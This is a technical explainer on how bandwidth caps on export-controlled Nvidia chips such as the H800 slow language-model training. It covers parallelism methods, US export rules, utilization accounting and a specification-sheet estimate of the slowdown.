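# Measuring how much bandwidth limits on AI chips slow model training

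## Bandwidth caps on AI chips and why they can slow training

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google TPU. Its usefulness depends on its arithmetic speed and its bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can exchange with its own memory and with other chips. A bandwidth cap deliberately limits that exchange but leaves the chip's peak arithmetic speed largely unchanged. The best-known capped chips are the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for Chinese customers after the United States restricted exports of its A100 and H100 in October 2022. They do AI arithmetic as fast as the originals, but their links to other chips are slower.

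Halving the speed of a link less than doubles training time, because the chips spend much of their time computing and can often send data while they compute. A bandwidth cap lengthens a run by adding exposed communication, which is transfer time that does not overlap with computation. The slowdown (training time on capped chips divided by training time on uncapped chips, minus one) therefore depends on how much data the training method sends over the capped path and how well the software overlaps those transfers with computation.

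A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. In the forward pass of each training step, the accelerators take in a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute the model's predictions layer by layer. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse to compute how each parameter should change. The resulting list of changes is called the gradient, and the step ends when the accelerators apply it. A large training run repeats this step many thousands of times on thousands of accelerators.

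### Where data moves

The shortest path data takes is between an accelerator's memory and its arithmetic units. On the server version of the H100, this path carries 3,350 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, so their speed depends mostly on the arithmetic units. Other operations, such as rescaling a layer's outputs or updating the model's weights at the end of a step, do very little arithmetic per byte, so memory bandwidth limits their speed.

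The scale-up link is the fast connection among accelerators in one server or rack. Nvidia's is called NVLink. In a standard H100 server, it connects eight accelerators and gives each one 900 GB/s of total bandwidth, 450 GB/s in each direction simultaneously.

The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects servers to one another. Each H100 in such a server typically has its own network adapter, which runs at 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) in each direction. The bandwidth available to each chip therefore drops from 3,350 GB/s to its own memory to 450 GB/s to other chips in the server, a factor of about seven, and then to 50 GB/s between servers, a factor of nine.

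### How engineers split a model, and what they send

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB when each parameter is a 16-bit number, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory. Training also needs room for the gradient and for running averages of past gradients, which brings the total to roughly a terabyte. Engineers therefore have to divide the work across chips, which they do in four main ways. The figures below assume a model with the shape of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers, reading text in sequences of 4,096 tokens.

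Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Once per step, before updating the parameters, the accelerators average their gradients across the copies to keep the copies from drifting apart. They usually do this by passing pieces of the gradient around a ring, and each accelerator sends almost twice the amount of gradient it holds. The copies generally sit in different servers, so this traffic runs over the scale-out network. Much of it can overlap with arithmetic, because the gradient for the last layers is ready while the accelerators are still working on the earlier ones. A common variant saves memory by storing only a slice of the parameters on each accelerator and fetching the rest just before use, which increases traffic by about half.

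Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several accelerators. With eight accelerators, for example, each multiplies every token by its own slice of the layer's matrices, and the group must then add up the partial results before continuing. The standard scheme requires two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 320 for the whole model. Each exchange covers 67 MB per sequence, so the total exceeds 21 GB per sequence. The next calculation usually has to wait for the sum, which makes this traffic hard to overlap with computation. Engineers therefore almost always confine tensor parallelism to the scale-up link, and a cap on that link harms this kind of parallelism most directly.

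Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different accelerators, as on an assembly line. The accelerator that holds layers 1 to 20 sends its output to the one that holds layers 21 to 40, and later receives a gradient of the same size back. Each transfer is again 67 megabytes per sequence, but transfers happen only at the boundaries between stages. Four stages require six transfers, compared with 320 exchanges under tensor parallelism, which the scale-out network can handle. The main drawback is that some stages sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. An engineer whose scale-up link is slow can use less tensor parallelism and more pipeline parallelism, which reduces the time spent waiting for data but adds this idle time.

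Expert parallelism places the sub-networks, or "experts", of a mixture-of-experts model on different accelerators. The model sends each token through only a few of its many experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token's 8,192 numbers (16 kilobytes) travel to every accelerator that holds one of its chosen experts, and the results travel back. The backward pass repeats both transfers. The destinations depend on the text, so the load is uneven and hard to schedule. With enough experts, the traffic extends beyond the server and crosses both the scale-up link and the scale-out network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on H800s, is a mixture-of-experts model.

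Large runs combine several of these methods, so no single figure describes how much a slower link slows training. The same cap may barely slow a run that relies on data and pipeline parallelism, but delay a run at every layer if it relies on tensor parallelism.

### Full and capped chips

The table covers the server versions of the chips. The A100 and A800 figures are for the versions with 80 GB of memory. Arithmetic speed is for 16-bit numbers, the usual measure for training.

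| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Scale-up link, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 4,800 | 900 |

Nvidia builds its scale-up link from separate 50 GB/s connections. The A100 has twelve and the H100 has eighteen, while the A800 and H800 have eight each. A transfer limited purely by the link's bandwidth therefore takes 1.5 times as long on an A800 as on an A100, and 2.25 times as long on an H800 as on an H100. The A800 and H800 kept the same memory bandwidth and network adapter speed as the original chips. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on high-precision 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physical simulation but hardly at all for training language models.

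The H20, a later chip for China, has the opposite design to a bandwidth-capped chip. It has the H100's full link speed and faster memory, but only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Comparing the H20 with the H100 therefore gives almost no information about how much slow links delay training.

Sources disagree about the bandwidth of the H800's link. The best-supported figure is 400 GB/s. Reuters saw a specification sheet with that number, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100, according to its report republished by LBCI as *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023). A figure of 300 GB/s also circulates. It most likely comes from early press accounts that put the H800 at about half the H100's rate, because the plug-in card version of the H100 has a 600 GB/s link. The 400 GB/s is a two-way total, so an H800 can send at most 200 GB/s. Comparing that 200 with the H100's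 two-way 900 wrongly suggests that Nvidia removed 78% of the bandwidth, when the like-for-like cut is 56%. Network adapter speeds add to the confusion because manufacturers quote them one way and in bits.

### The rules behind the designs

A bandwidth threshold in US export controls shaped the design of the A800 and H800. The US Commerce Department introduced these controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the threshold as 600 GB/s or more, added up in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs except its connections to volatile memory. A chip needed a licence only if it also passed a limit on arithmetic performance, equivalent to 4,800 in total processing performance (TPP), the unit regulators now use. TPP is roughly a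 chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, which gives the A100 312 × 16 = 4,992.

Nvidia could have avoided the rule by cutting the A100's arithmetic speed by 4% or by slowing its links, and it slowed the links. The choice was even easier for the H100, which, at nearly 16,000 TPP, would have had to lose more than two thirds of its arithmetic speed to get under the limit. The H800's eight NVLink connections provide 400 GB/s and its connection to the host computer adds about 128 GB/s, for a total of about 528 GB/s. Nvidia set this bandwidth to fit the regulation, and there is no sign that anyone derived the regulation's 600 GB/s limit from a measured effect on training.

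A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. The rule itself, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains that the bureau had learned that certain chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside them. The bureau didn't name the chips or quantify "nearly" in that statement, but it did judge that its own cap had limited training capability too little. It cited open-source reporting, public comments and intelligence as the basis for its revisions.

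From then on, whatever its bandwidth, a chip needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800 or if it combined a lower TPP with a high performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres). The department added the density test so that buyers could not simply combine many smaller chips. A lower tier of control began at 2,400 TPP, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The A800 and H800 now fell under the controls. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds. Because the rules no longer limited bandwidth, Nvidia had no reason to slow its chips' memory or links.

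Bandwidth limits returned to the rules in April 2025. On 9 April, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a company statement in 3DTested's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Intel gave its customers specific thresholds, according to press reports relayed by TrendForce, a market research firm: 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together. The H20 exceeds the thresholds, as Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA and AMD Followed by Intel... US Expands Export Controls on China* also noted, and its specifications show that this is because of its memory. Its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s is nearly three times the limit, while its links, at about 1,030 GB/s including the host connection,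 are below the input and output limit.

The next change, in January 2026, affected how officials review export applications. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), they consider exports to China and Macau case by case if a chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that meet both conditions. The memory figure covers all the chip's working memory, inside or outside the processor's package. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but exporters must state it, again as a two-way total over all inputs and outputs, and an independent laboratory must check it.

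The 2026 rule also gives manufacturers little reason to design another H800. It covers chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published, and exporters must explain any changes to a chip's specifications since launch. The H200 meets the limits with its memory and links at full speed.

As of early December 2026, the January limits still govern the review of licence applications. The April 2025 thresholds determine whether a chip needs a licence at all, and the January text neither repeats nor withdraws them. They may yet become law, because a published text of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, contains the same three figures of 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700 GB/s. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill to the annual defence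 act, but Congress has not yet passed it. The newest rule in force, on remote access to data centres abroad, bases its threshold on arithmetic performance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

### The estimate of 10% to 30%

The best-known estimate of how much the H800's bandwidth cap slows AI work comes from Reuters, which reported on 3 May 2023 that the chip would probably take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs. Newspapers and broadcasters, including the Taipei Times (2023), reprinted the story, and people have continued to cite the range since.

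The slowdown range that Reuters reported rested on expert opinion. Reuters named only one source for it, Naveen Rao, then chief executive of MosaicML, a start-up that helped customers train models on limited hardware. Rao estimated a "10-30 percent system slowdown" and added that there were algorithmic ways around the problem. Reuters mentioned no test and did not specify a model, cluster size or software. Nvidia had not yet begun to ship the H800 in high volumes. Rao was well placed to make an estimate, but his line of business may have inclined him to think the slowdown manageable.

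The other figures in the story are weaker evidence still. The doubling of costs seems to come from an unnamed industry source, who illustrated what a company could afford by reasoning that if a chip took twice as long, a training run would cost $20 million instead of $10 million. Tencent's estimate that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four compares the H800 with Tencent's existing equipment, so it cannot show how much performance the cap removed. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software company Anyscale, offered no measurements. Dally predicted that the gap between Chinese and US chips would grow quickly as training requirements rose, while Daniel thought that the trend towards smaller models had lessened the impact.

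The wording is also ambiguous. Reuters wrote of tasks taking longer, but a "system slowdown" of 30% could mean that the system processes 30% fewer tokens per second, which would make training take 43% longer.

Still, we can work out how much communication time a slowdown of 10% to 30% would require. Suppose exposed transfers over the scale-up link take up a share *f* of each step on an H100. On an H800 they last 2.25 times as long, so the step grows by 1.25 × *f*. A slowdown of 10% then requires *f* to be 8%, and a slowdown of 30% requires 24%. The true requirement may be lower, because some transfers that finish during the arithmetic at 900 GB/s will outlast it at 400 GB/s. Shares of this size are believable for a run that relies on tensor parallelism, but for a run that avoids it, even a 10% slowdown may be too high an estimate.

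## Defining the penalty: utilization, training time and the comparison case

Estimates of how much a bandwidth cap slows training are comparable only if they measure the same quantity and compare the capped chips with the same alternative. Some authors report training time, while others report tokens per second or utilization, which is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. These measures can give quite different percentages for the same pair of runs.

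### Training time and throughput

Time to train is the time a full run takes to reach a fixed number of tokens or a fixed quality. If the model and training method stay the same, these two targets are nearly equivalent, so engineers can time a few hundred steps and extrapolate. They can't do this if they change something that affects how much the model learns from each token.

MLPerf Training, the industry's standard speed test, measures time to a fixed quality for this reason. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier that needed 64 passes through its data with batches of about 4,000 images, but more than 80 with batches of about 16,000. The larger batches raised the total computation by 30%.

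Batch size also affects how much a slow link delays training. Under data parallelism, the chips exchange gradients once per step, so doubling the batch halves the number of exchanges per token. A test that used larger batches on the capped chips could therefore show a small drop in tokens per second but leave out the extra tokens needed to train the model with those batches.

Benchmark runs are much shorter than real training runs. Nvidia reported in June 2026 that 8,192 of its GB300 chips finished the MLPerf test based on DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes. That is 276 chip-hours, about a ten-thousandth of the H800 chip-hours DeepSeek used to pretrain the model itself (pretraining is the main stage of training, on general text). The GB300 is faster than the H800, but nowhere near 10,000 times as fast, so the gap is mostly due to the benchmark doing much less training.

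Accelerator-hours per trillion tokens is a convenient measure for real runs. It is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they take to process a trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 H800-hours, or 3.7 days on the company's 2,048 chips. If capped and uncapped clusters of the same size train the same model, the slowdown is the capped cluster's figure divided by the uncapped cluster's, minus one. This calculation doesn't require counting arithmetic operations.

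Slowdown and throughput loss describe the same delay in different ways. Suppose a run takes 100 days on uncapped chips and 134 days on capped ones. The slowdown is 34%. But the capped cluster processes the same tokens over 134 days, so its daily output is 100/134, or 75%, of the uncapped cluster's, and the throughput loss is only 25%. In general:

throughput loss = slowdown / (1 + slowdown)

slowdown = throughput loss / (1 − throughput loss)

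The difference between slowdown and throughput loss hardly matters for small effects, since a 5% slowdown is a 4.8% throughput loss, but it grows quickly as the effect gets larger. Some papers report a ratio instead of either percentage, as *TRANSIT* (2026) does for training throughput at two network speeds. A ratio of 1.5 there means a 50% slowdown and a 33% throughput loss.

### Model FLOPs utilization

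A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the rate of arithmetic that the model requires, as a share of what the hardware could do at its peak:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of accelerators × peak operations per second of each)

Engineers can read tokens per second from the training log and the peak from the specification sheet. The operations per token come from a formula, which Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives in its textbook form:

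operations per token = 6 × P + 12 × L × d × s

Here P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and s the sequence length in tokens.

The 6 comes from the matrix multiplications. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes four, because the accelerators must calculate how the error depends on both the inputs and the parameters of each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, P includes only the active parameters, which are the ones a given token passes through.

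The other term covers attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its sequence. Attention multiplies tokens by tokens, not tokens by parameters, so 6 × P does not include it. For a model with the shape of Llama 2 70B and sequences of 4,096 tokens, the parameters account for 420 billion operations per token and attention adds 32 billion, about 8% more. The share varies a lot between models. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out of its MFU; including it would add about 2%. *ForgeTrain* (2026) reports that attention makes up 18.8% of all operations in a model with 0.5 billion parameters at a length of 4,096 tokens, so leaving it out would distort the result.

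Authors also count attention in different ways. A language model lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so half of the token-by-token matrix is unnecessary, and efficient software skips most of that half. The factor of 12 counts the full matrix, and authors who count only the necessary half use 6 instead.

Hardware FLOPs utilization includes work that the accelerators repeat. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. MFU excludes this repeated work because the model doesn't require it. If the accelerators repeat the whole forward pass, they do about eight operations per parameter instead of six, so hardware utilization is a third higher than MFU.

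*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports that a model of 175 billion parameters took 18.13 seconds per step on A100s with full recomputation. Recomputing only the parts that need little computation, and splitting the layers in a better way, cut this to 13.75 seconds, with an MFU of 51.4% and a hardware utilization of 52.8%. These figures imply that the slower version had an MFU of about 39% and a hardware utilization of about 52%. The chips were about equally busy in both cases, but a quarter of the arithmetic in the slower version was repeated work.

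This matters for capped chips because engineers who use less tensor parallelism to reduce traffic on a slow link may run short of memory and have to recompute more. MFU would then reflect part of the slowdown that hardware utilization misses. The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display is even less informative. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that it can stay high while MFU falls if the chip is waiting for data from memory.

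MFU also has weaknesses, one of which is that it depends on a correct count of operations. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, examined a training job at Nvidia that reported an MFU of 54.27%, apparently one of the best in the company's fleet. The software had counted operations as if the model's experts worked on 2,048 numbers per token, but the model first compressed each token to 512. With the count corrected, the MFU was 18.45%. Counters on the chips, which also register repeated work and padding, measured utilization at 25.58%. An error this large far exceeds any plausible effect of the H800's cap.

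MFU's other weakness is that it can't separate the causes of lost speed. If MFU is 40%, the missing 60% can include losses from idle pipeline stages, operations limited by memory bandwidth and a reduced clock speed, as well as from communication. The H100's official peak is based on its matrix units running at 1,830 MHz, but when Pedersen and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications continuously on an H100, power and heat limits held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz. At that clock speed, even a run with no communication could reach only 74% of the official peak.

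### One run, several utilization figures

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800-hours, not counting 124,000 hours for later stages. Leaving out attention, the calculation runs as follows:

- Operations per token: 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion.
- Operations in the whole run: 222 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴.
- Accelerator-seconds: 2.664 million × 3,600 = 9.59 billion.
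- Operations per second per chip: 3.29 × 10²⁴ / 9.59 billion = 343 trillion.

The MFU is 35% when measured against the H800's peak for 16-bit numbers, which is 989 trillion operations per second. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and the MFU against that peak is 17%.

DeepSeek's own later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), reports an MFU of 43.7% counting the full attention matrix and 38.9% counting only the half that the model needs. Both are measured against the 16-bit peak. The table compares these figures with the calculation above.

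| What the count includes | Operations per token (billion) | Operations per second per chip (trillion) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 222 | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Parameters and half the attention matrix | 250 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Parameters and the full attention matrix | about 280 | 432 | 44% | 22% |

Zhao and colleagues give a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 1,542 tokens per second per chip. Multiplying this by their 250 billion operations per token gives 385 trillion operations per second, which matches the rate they report. So the six percentages in the table describe the same chips running at the same speed, and the differences come entirely from the choice of what to count and which peak to divide by.

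Neither peak is quite right for a run that mixes number formats. Pedersen and colleagues use an effective peak, the speed the chip would reach if it did each part of the work at the peak for that part's format. For example, if 80% of DeepSeek's operations had used 8-bit numbers and the rest 16-bit numbers, the effective peak would have been about 1,650 trillion operations per second. The MFU would then have been 23%, counting only half the attention matrix.

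Mixing these conventions can create a false penalty. Someone who used 43.7% for one cluster and 35% for another would conclude that the second took 25% longer to train the model, even though the true difference here is zero. A 25% penalty is near the top of the range that Reuters reported for the H800.

### When the peak changes too

If two clusters have the same number of chips and train the same model, their MFUs give the slowdown through this formula:

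slowdown = (uncapped MFU × uncapped peak) / (capped MFU × capped peak) − 1

The H100 and H800 have the same peak speed for AI arithmetic, so the difference in training time depends only on the ratio of their MFUs, rather than the gap in percentage points. If MFU drops from 45% on an H100 to 39% on an H800, the gap is six percentage points but the run takes 15% longer.

When a cap also lowers a chip's peak speed, comparing MFUs alone can make the slower chip look faster. The H20 has a peak of only 148 trillion operations per second but full-speed links and fast memory, so keeping its arithmetic units busy is relatively easy. If a model trains at 60% MFU on the H20 and 35% on the H100, the H20 delivers 89 trillion operations per second and the H100 delivers 346 trillion. Training then takes almost four times as long on the H20, despite its higher MFU.

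Changing the number format has the same effect on a single type of chip. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 Nvidia GB200 chips in which engineers sometimes switched from a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats to 16-bit only. Training speed stayed about the same, but MFU rose because the chip's 16-bit peak is lower. In all such cases, it is safer to compare tokens per second, or accelerator-hours per trillion tokens, for the same model.

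### Failures and restarts

MFU describes only the training loop. In a long run on thousands of chips, some hardware will fail, and the engineers then have to reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. This adds to the time to train but doesn't lower an MFU measured while training was running smoothly.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, note that a job could sustain 95% MFU on every step and still spend only 60% of its time on new data. They work at Meta on recommendation models, which train in short jobs. They calculate that a single 51-minute start-up would take only 0.2% of a three-week language-model run, so repeated failures matter more in such a run than the first start. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a pretraining run on 504 GPUs in which loading took an average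 of 33 minutes per restart. At one restart a day, loading would take up 2.3% of the time, plus the time spent repeating work.

The total can be much larger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% in steady operation, but 18% when it includes the warm-up after restarts. At the lower rate, the run takes 17% longer, which is as large as many estimates of the H800's entire penalty.

Failures don't distort a comparison between capped and uncapped chips if both clusters lose the same share of their time. Comparing the steady speed of one run with the total duration of another does distort it, and this is an easy mistake to make with published reports. DeepSeek's apparent total of 2.664 million hours for the whole run equals exactly 180,000 hours per trillion tokens times 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 180,000 matches the steady speed that Zhao and colleagues later reported. DeepSeek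 probably multiplied a rate by a token count, in which case the total leaves out any time lost to failures.

### What to compare the capped chips with

Even with a consistent measure, the size of the penalty depends on how much the engineers are allowed to change when they move to capped chips. The table shows three possible comparisons for an imaginary model, using invented numbers. Each row gives the time to reach the same quality with the same number of chips.

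| Comparison | Uncapped chips | Capped chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and same software on both | 100 days | 134 days | 34% |
| Same model, software tuned for each | 96 days | 110 days | 15% |
| Model and software designed for each | 84 days | 88 days | 5% |

Running the same software on both chips measures the penalty before adaptation. This penalty is the easiest to measure because only the link differs, and it's the right comparison for measuring how sensitive a particular training setup is to bandwidth. But a lab about to spend two months on a training run would normally adjust its software first, so the result overstates what a competent buyer of capped chips would lose.

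Tuning the software separately for each chip shows how much longer a competent lab would need to train a given model. The tuning has to be equally thorough on both sides, which is difficult to verify. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for the best settings for training an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s with two popular training programs. The best step time was 1.50 seconds for TorchTitan and 0.44 seconds for Megatron-LM. With the settings that had worked best for TorchTitan, Megatron-LM took 1.3 seconds on the same hardware, about three times as long as with its own best settings. A modest difference in tuning effort could therefore outweigh the effect of a cap, or create an apparent effect where there is none.

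A related mistake is to tune only for the capped chips. In the invented example, tuning cuts the capped run from 134 days to 110. Some of the same improvements could also cut the uncapped run from 100 days to 96, so the penalty after adaptation is 15%. Comparing the tuned capped run with the original 100 days would understate the penalty as 10%.

Comparing chips with both the model and the software designed for each one shows how much longer a lab with capped chips would need to produce an equally capable model. This comparison is the most relevant for judging export controls, and I expect it to give the smallest penalty in most cases. It is also the hardest to carry out, because no lab designs and trains a large model twice just to measure the difference. The MLPerf benchmark similarly separates a closed division, where everyone must train an equivalent model, from an open division, where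 competitors can change the model to suit their hardware.

The first two rows of the table require the engineers to hold more fixed than the last row does. The number of chips should stay the same, because communication usually takes a larger share of the time in a larger cluster, so a slowdown measured on 16 chips may not apply to 2,048. Batch size should also stay the same, for the reasons given earlier.

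Longer sequences make a slow link look less harmful, because attention then needs more arithmetic per token while tensor parallelism sends the same amount of data per token. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic has the opposite effect unless engineers also shrink the data they send, because it can halve the computing time, which leaves less time to overlap transfers with computation.

If engineers may change the model itself, most of these conditions no longer make sense. A different model may need a different batch size or learn more from each token, so training on the same number of tokens doesn't imply equal quality. The comparison then has to hold the number of chips and the target quality constant, and let the engineers choose the rest.

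Nobody can run the full-redesign comparison directly, but simpler tests can put bounds on the full-redesign penalty. One test runs the best model design for uncapped chips on both kinds of chip, with software tuned for each. This gives an upper bound, because only the capped chips could train faster with a different design. The same test with the best design for capped chips gives a lower bound, since only the uncapped chips could then gain from a redesign.

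DeepSeek-V3 is close to this second situation. Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the H800's slow links, so training the finished design on H100s might save very little time. The cap could still have slowed DeepSeek, because a team with H100s from the start might have chosen a different model and reached the same quality sooner.

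## A first estimate from the specification sheet

A chip's specification sheet and the shape of a model are enough to estimate roughly how much a bandwidth cap slows training before developers adapt to it. The estimate compares the time a chip spends on its share of the arithmetic with the time it spends sending data over the capped link. The result is a range, but it shows which models, and which ways of splitting them across chips, the cap is likely to slow down.

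### Arithmetic time and transfer time

The two basic formulas are simple divisions:

arithmetic time = operations per chip / operations per second

transfer time = bytes sent per chip / bytes per second

Both speeds are easy to misread on a specification sheet. Nvidia's headline 16-bit figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second, but *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, notes that this assumes matrices with a regular pattern of zeros. The figure for ordinary training is half that, and H100s usually reach only 80–85% of that lower figure. For the link, the calculation uses the one-way speeds, 450 GB/s on the H100 and 200 GB/s on the H800.

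The number of bytes sent depends on the kind of exchange. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, separate the payload (the size of the data that the chips need to share) from the traffic that crosses the network as a result. Tensor and data parallelism both use an all-reduce, which leaves every chip in a group with the sum of all the chips' data. In a ring all-reduce over *n* chips, each chip divides its payload into *n* pieces. For *n* − 1 rounds, it passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Another *n* − 1 rounds carry the finished sums around the ring. Each round sends 1/*n* of the payload, so:

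bytes sent per chip = 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × payload

The exchange of tokens in expert parallelism is called an all-to-all. If each token goes to *k* experts, spread evenly over *n* chips, then:

bytes sent per chip = *k* × (*n* − 1)/*n* × size of the chip's own tokens

This is an upper limit because existing systems send a token only once to each chip, even if several of its chosen experts are there, so the traffic depends on how many chips the token visits (*Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, 2026). For a model like DeepSeek-V3, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 exchanges per forward pass, two for each of its 58 mixture-of-experts layers. A 200 MB exchange takes 4 milliseconds (ms) at 50 GB/s, so 116 of them would take almost half a second if they did not overlap with computation.

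The last task is to combine the arithmetic time and the transfer time. A training step takes their sum if the chips never compute and send data simultaneously, or the longer of the two if computing and sending overlap perfectly.

### A worked example

This estimate uses one layer of a dense model (one without experts) with a width of 8,192, processing 8,192 tokens. Tensor parallelism splits the layer over the eight chips of one server. A standard layer has about 12 × width² parameters, or 805 million here. At two operations per parameter for each token, the forward pass takes 13.2 trillion operations excluding attention, or 1.65 trillion per chip. At 60% of the H100's 16-bit peak, the arithmetic takes 2.8 ms.

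The forward pass needs two all-reduces, each on 8,192 × 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 134 MB. For each one, a chip sends 1.75 times that amount, or 235 MB, so it sends 470 MB in total.

| Time for the forward pass of one layer | H100 (450 GB/s) | H800 (200 GB/s) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.8 ms | 2.8 ms | |
| Two all-reduces | 1.0 ms | 2.3 ms | |
| Total with no overlap | 3.8 ms | 5.1 ms | 34% |
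| Total with full overlap | 2.8 ms | 2.8 ms | 0% |

If half of each transfer overlaps with arithmetic, the slowdown is 20%.

A whole training step slows down less than the forward pass alone. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, but both passes need two all-reduces, so with no overlap the slowdown over both is 25%. With full recomputation, the chips also repeat the forward pass's all-reduces, which raises the slowdown to 27%.

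The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether real runs are closer to the sum or the maximum. *How To Scale Your Model* recommends planning with the maximum, because engineers can usually get close to it. For tensor parallelism on GPUs, the sum seems the better guide. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a formula that adds arithmetic, transfer and idle pipeline times. It predicted these components with about 95% accuracy in most of their tests on dense models of 1.5 to 145 billion parameters. They used measured bandwidth and chip utilization, so their result supports adding the times but doesn't show that specification sheets alone would predict them as well. In *HOCCL*, Fei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found that tensor-parallel and expert-parallel traffic overlapped little with computation when they trained two models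 on 32 H800s.

The measurements by Li and colleagues also allow a rough check on the 10% to 30% that Reuters reported. Tensor-parallel transfers took up 10% to 45% of each step across their eight set-ups. Four of these used Nvidia chips of the H100's generation with 400 GB/s links, the same speed as the H800's. If transfers take up the same share of each step on an H800, a full-speed link would cut the transfer time by a factor of 2.25, which implies the cap slows training by 6% to 33%. The match with Reuters is encouraging but loose, because the other four set-ups used older chips with different links.

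### Where the penalty begins

Doubling the number of tokens in the example doubles both the arithmetic and the bytes sent, so the slowdown stays the same. Width and the number of chips do change it. The useful quantity is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it sends. For the forward pass of a dense layer under tensor parallelism, the formulas above reduce to:

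operations per byte = 3 × width / (number of chips − 1)

The example layer performs about 3,500 operations for each byte it sends. In the time an H100 takes to send one byte, it can do about 1,300 operations at 60% of its peak. An H800 can do about 2,970, because its link takes longer to send the byte. With full overlap, the link causes no delay as long as the layer has more operations per byte than the chip can do in the time it takes to send one.

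| Width | Chips | Operations per byte | Slowdown with no overlap | Slowdown with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8 | 7,022 | 20% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 8,192 | 17% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 8 | 3,511 | 34% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 16 | 1,638 | 56% | 81% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 1,755 | 54% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 878 | 75% | 125% |

The row with 16 chips is hypothetical, since a standard H100 or H800 server has only eight.

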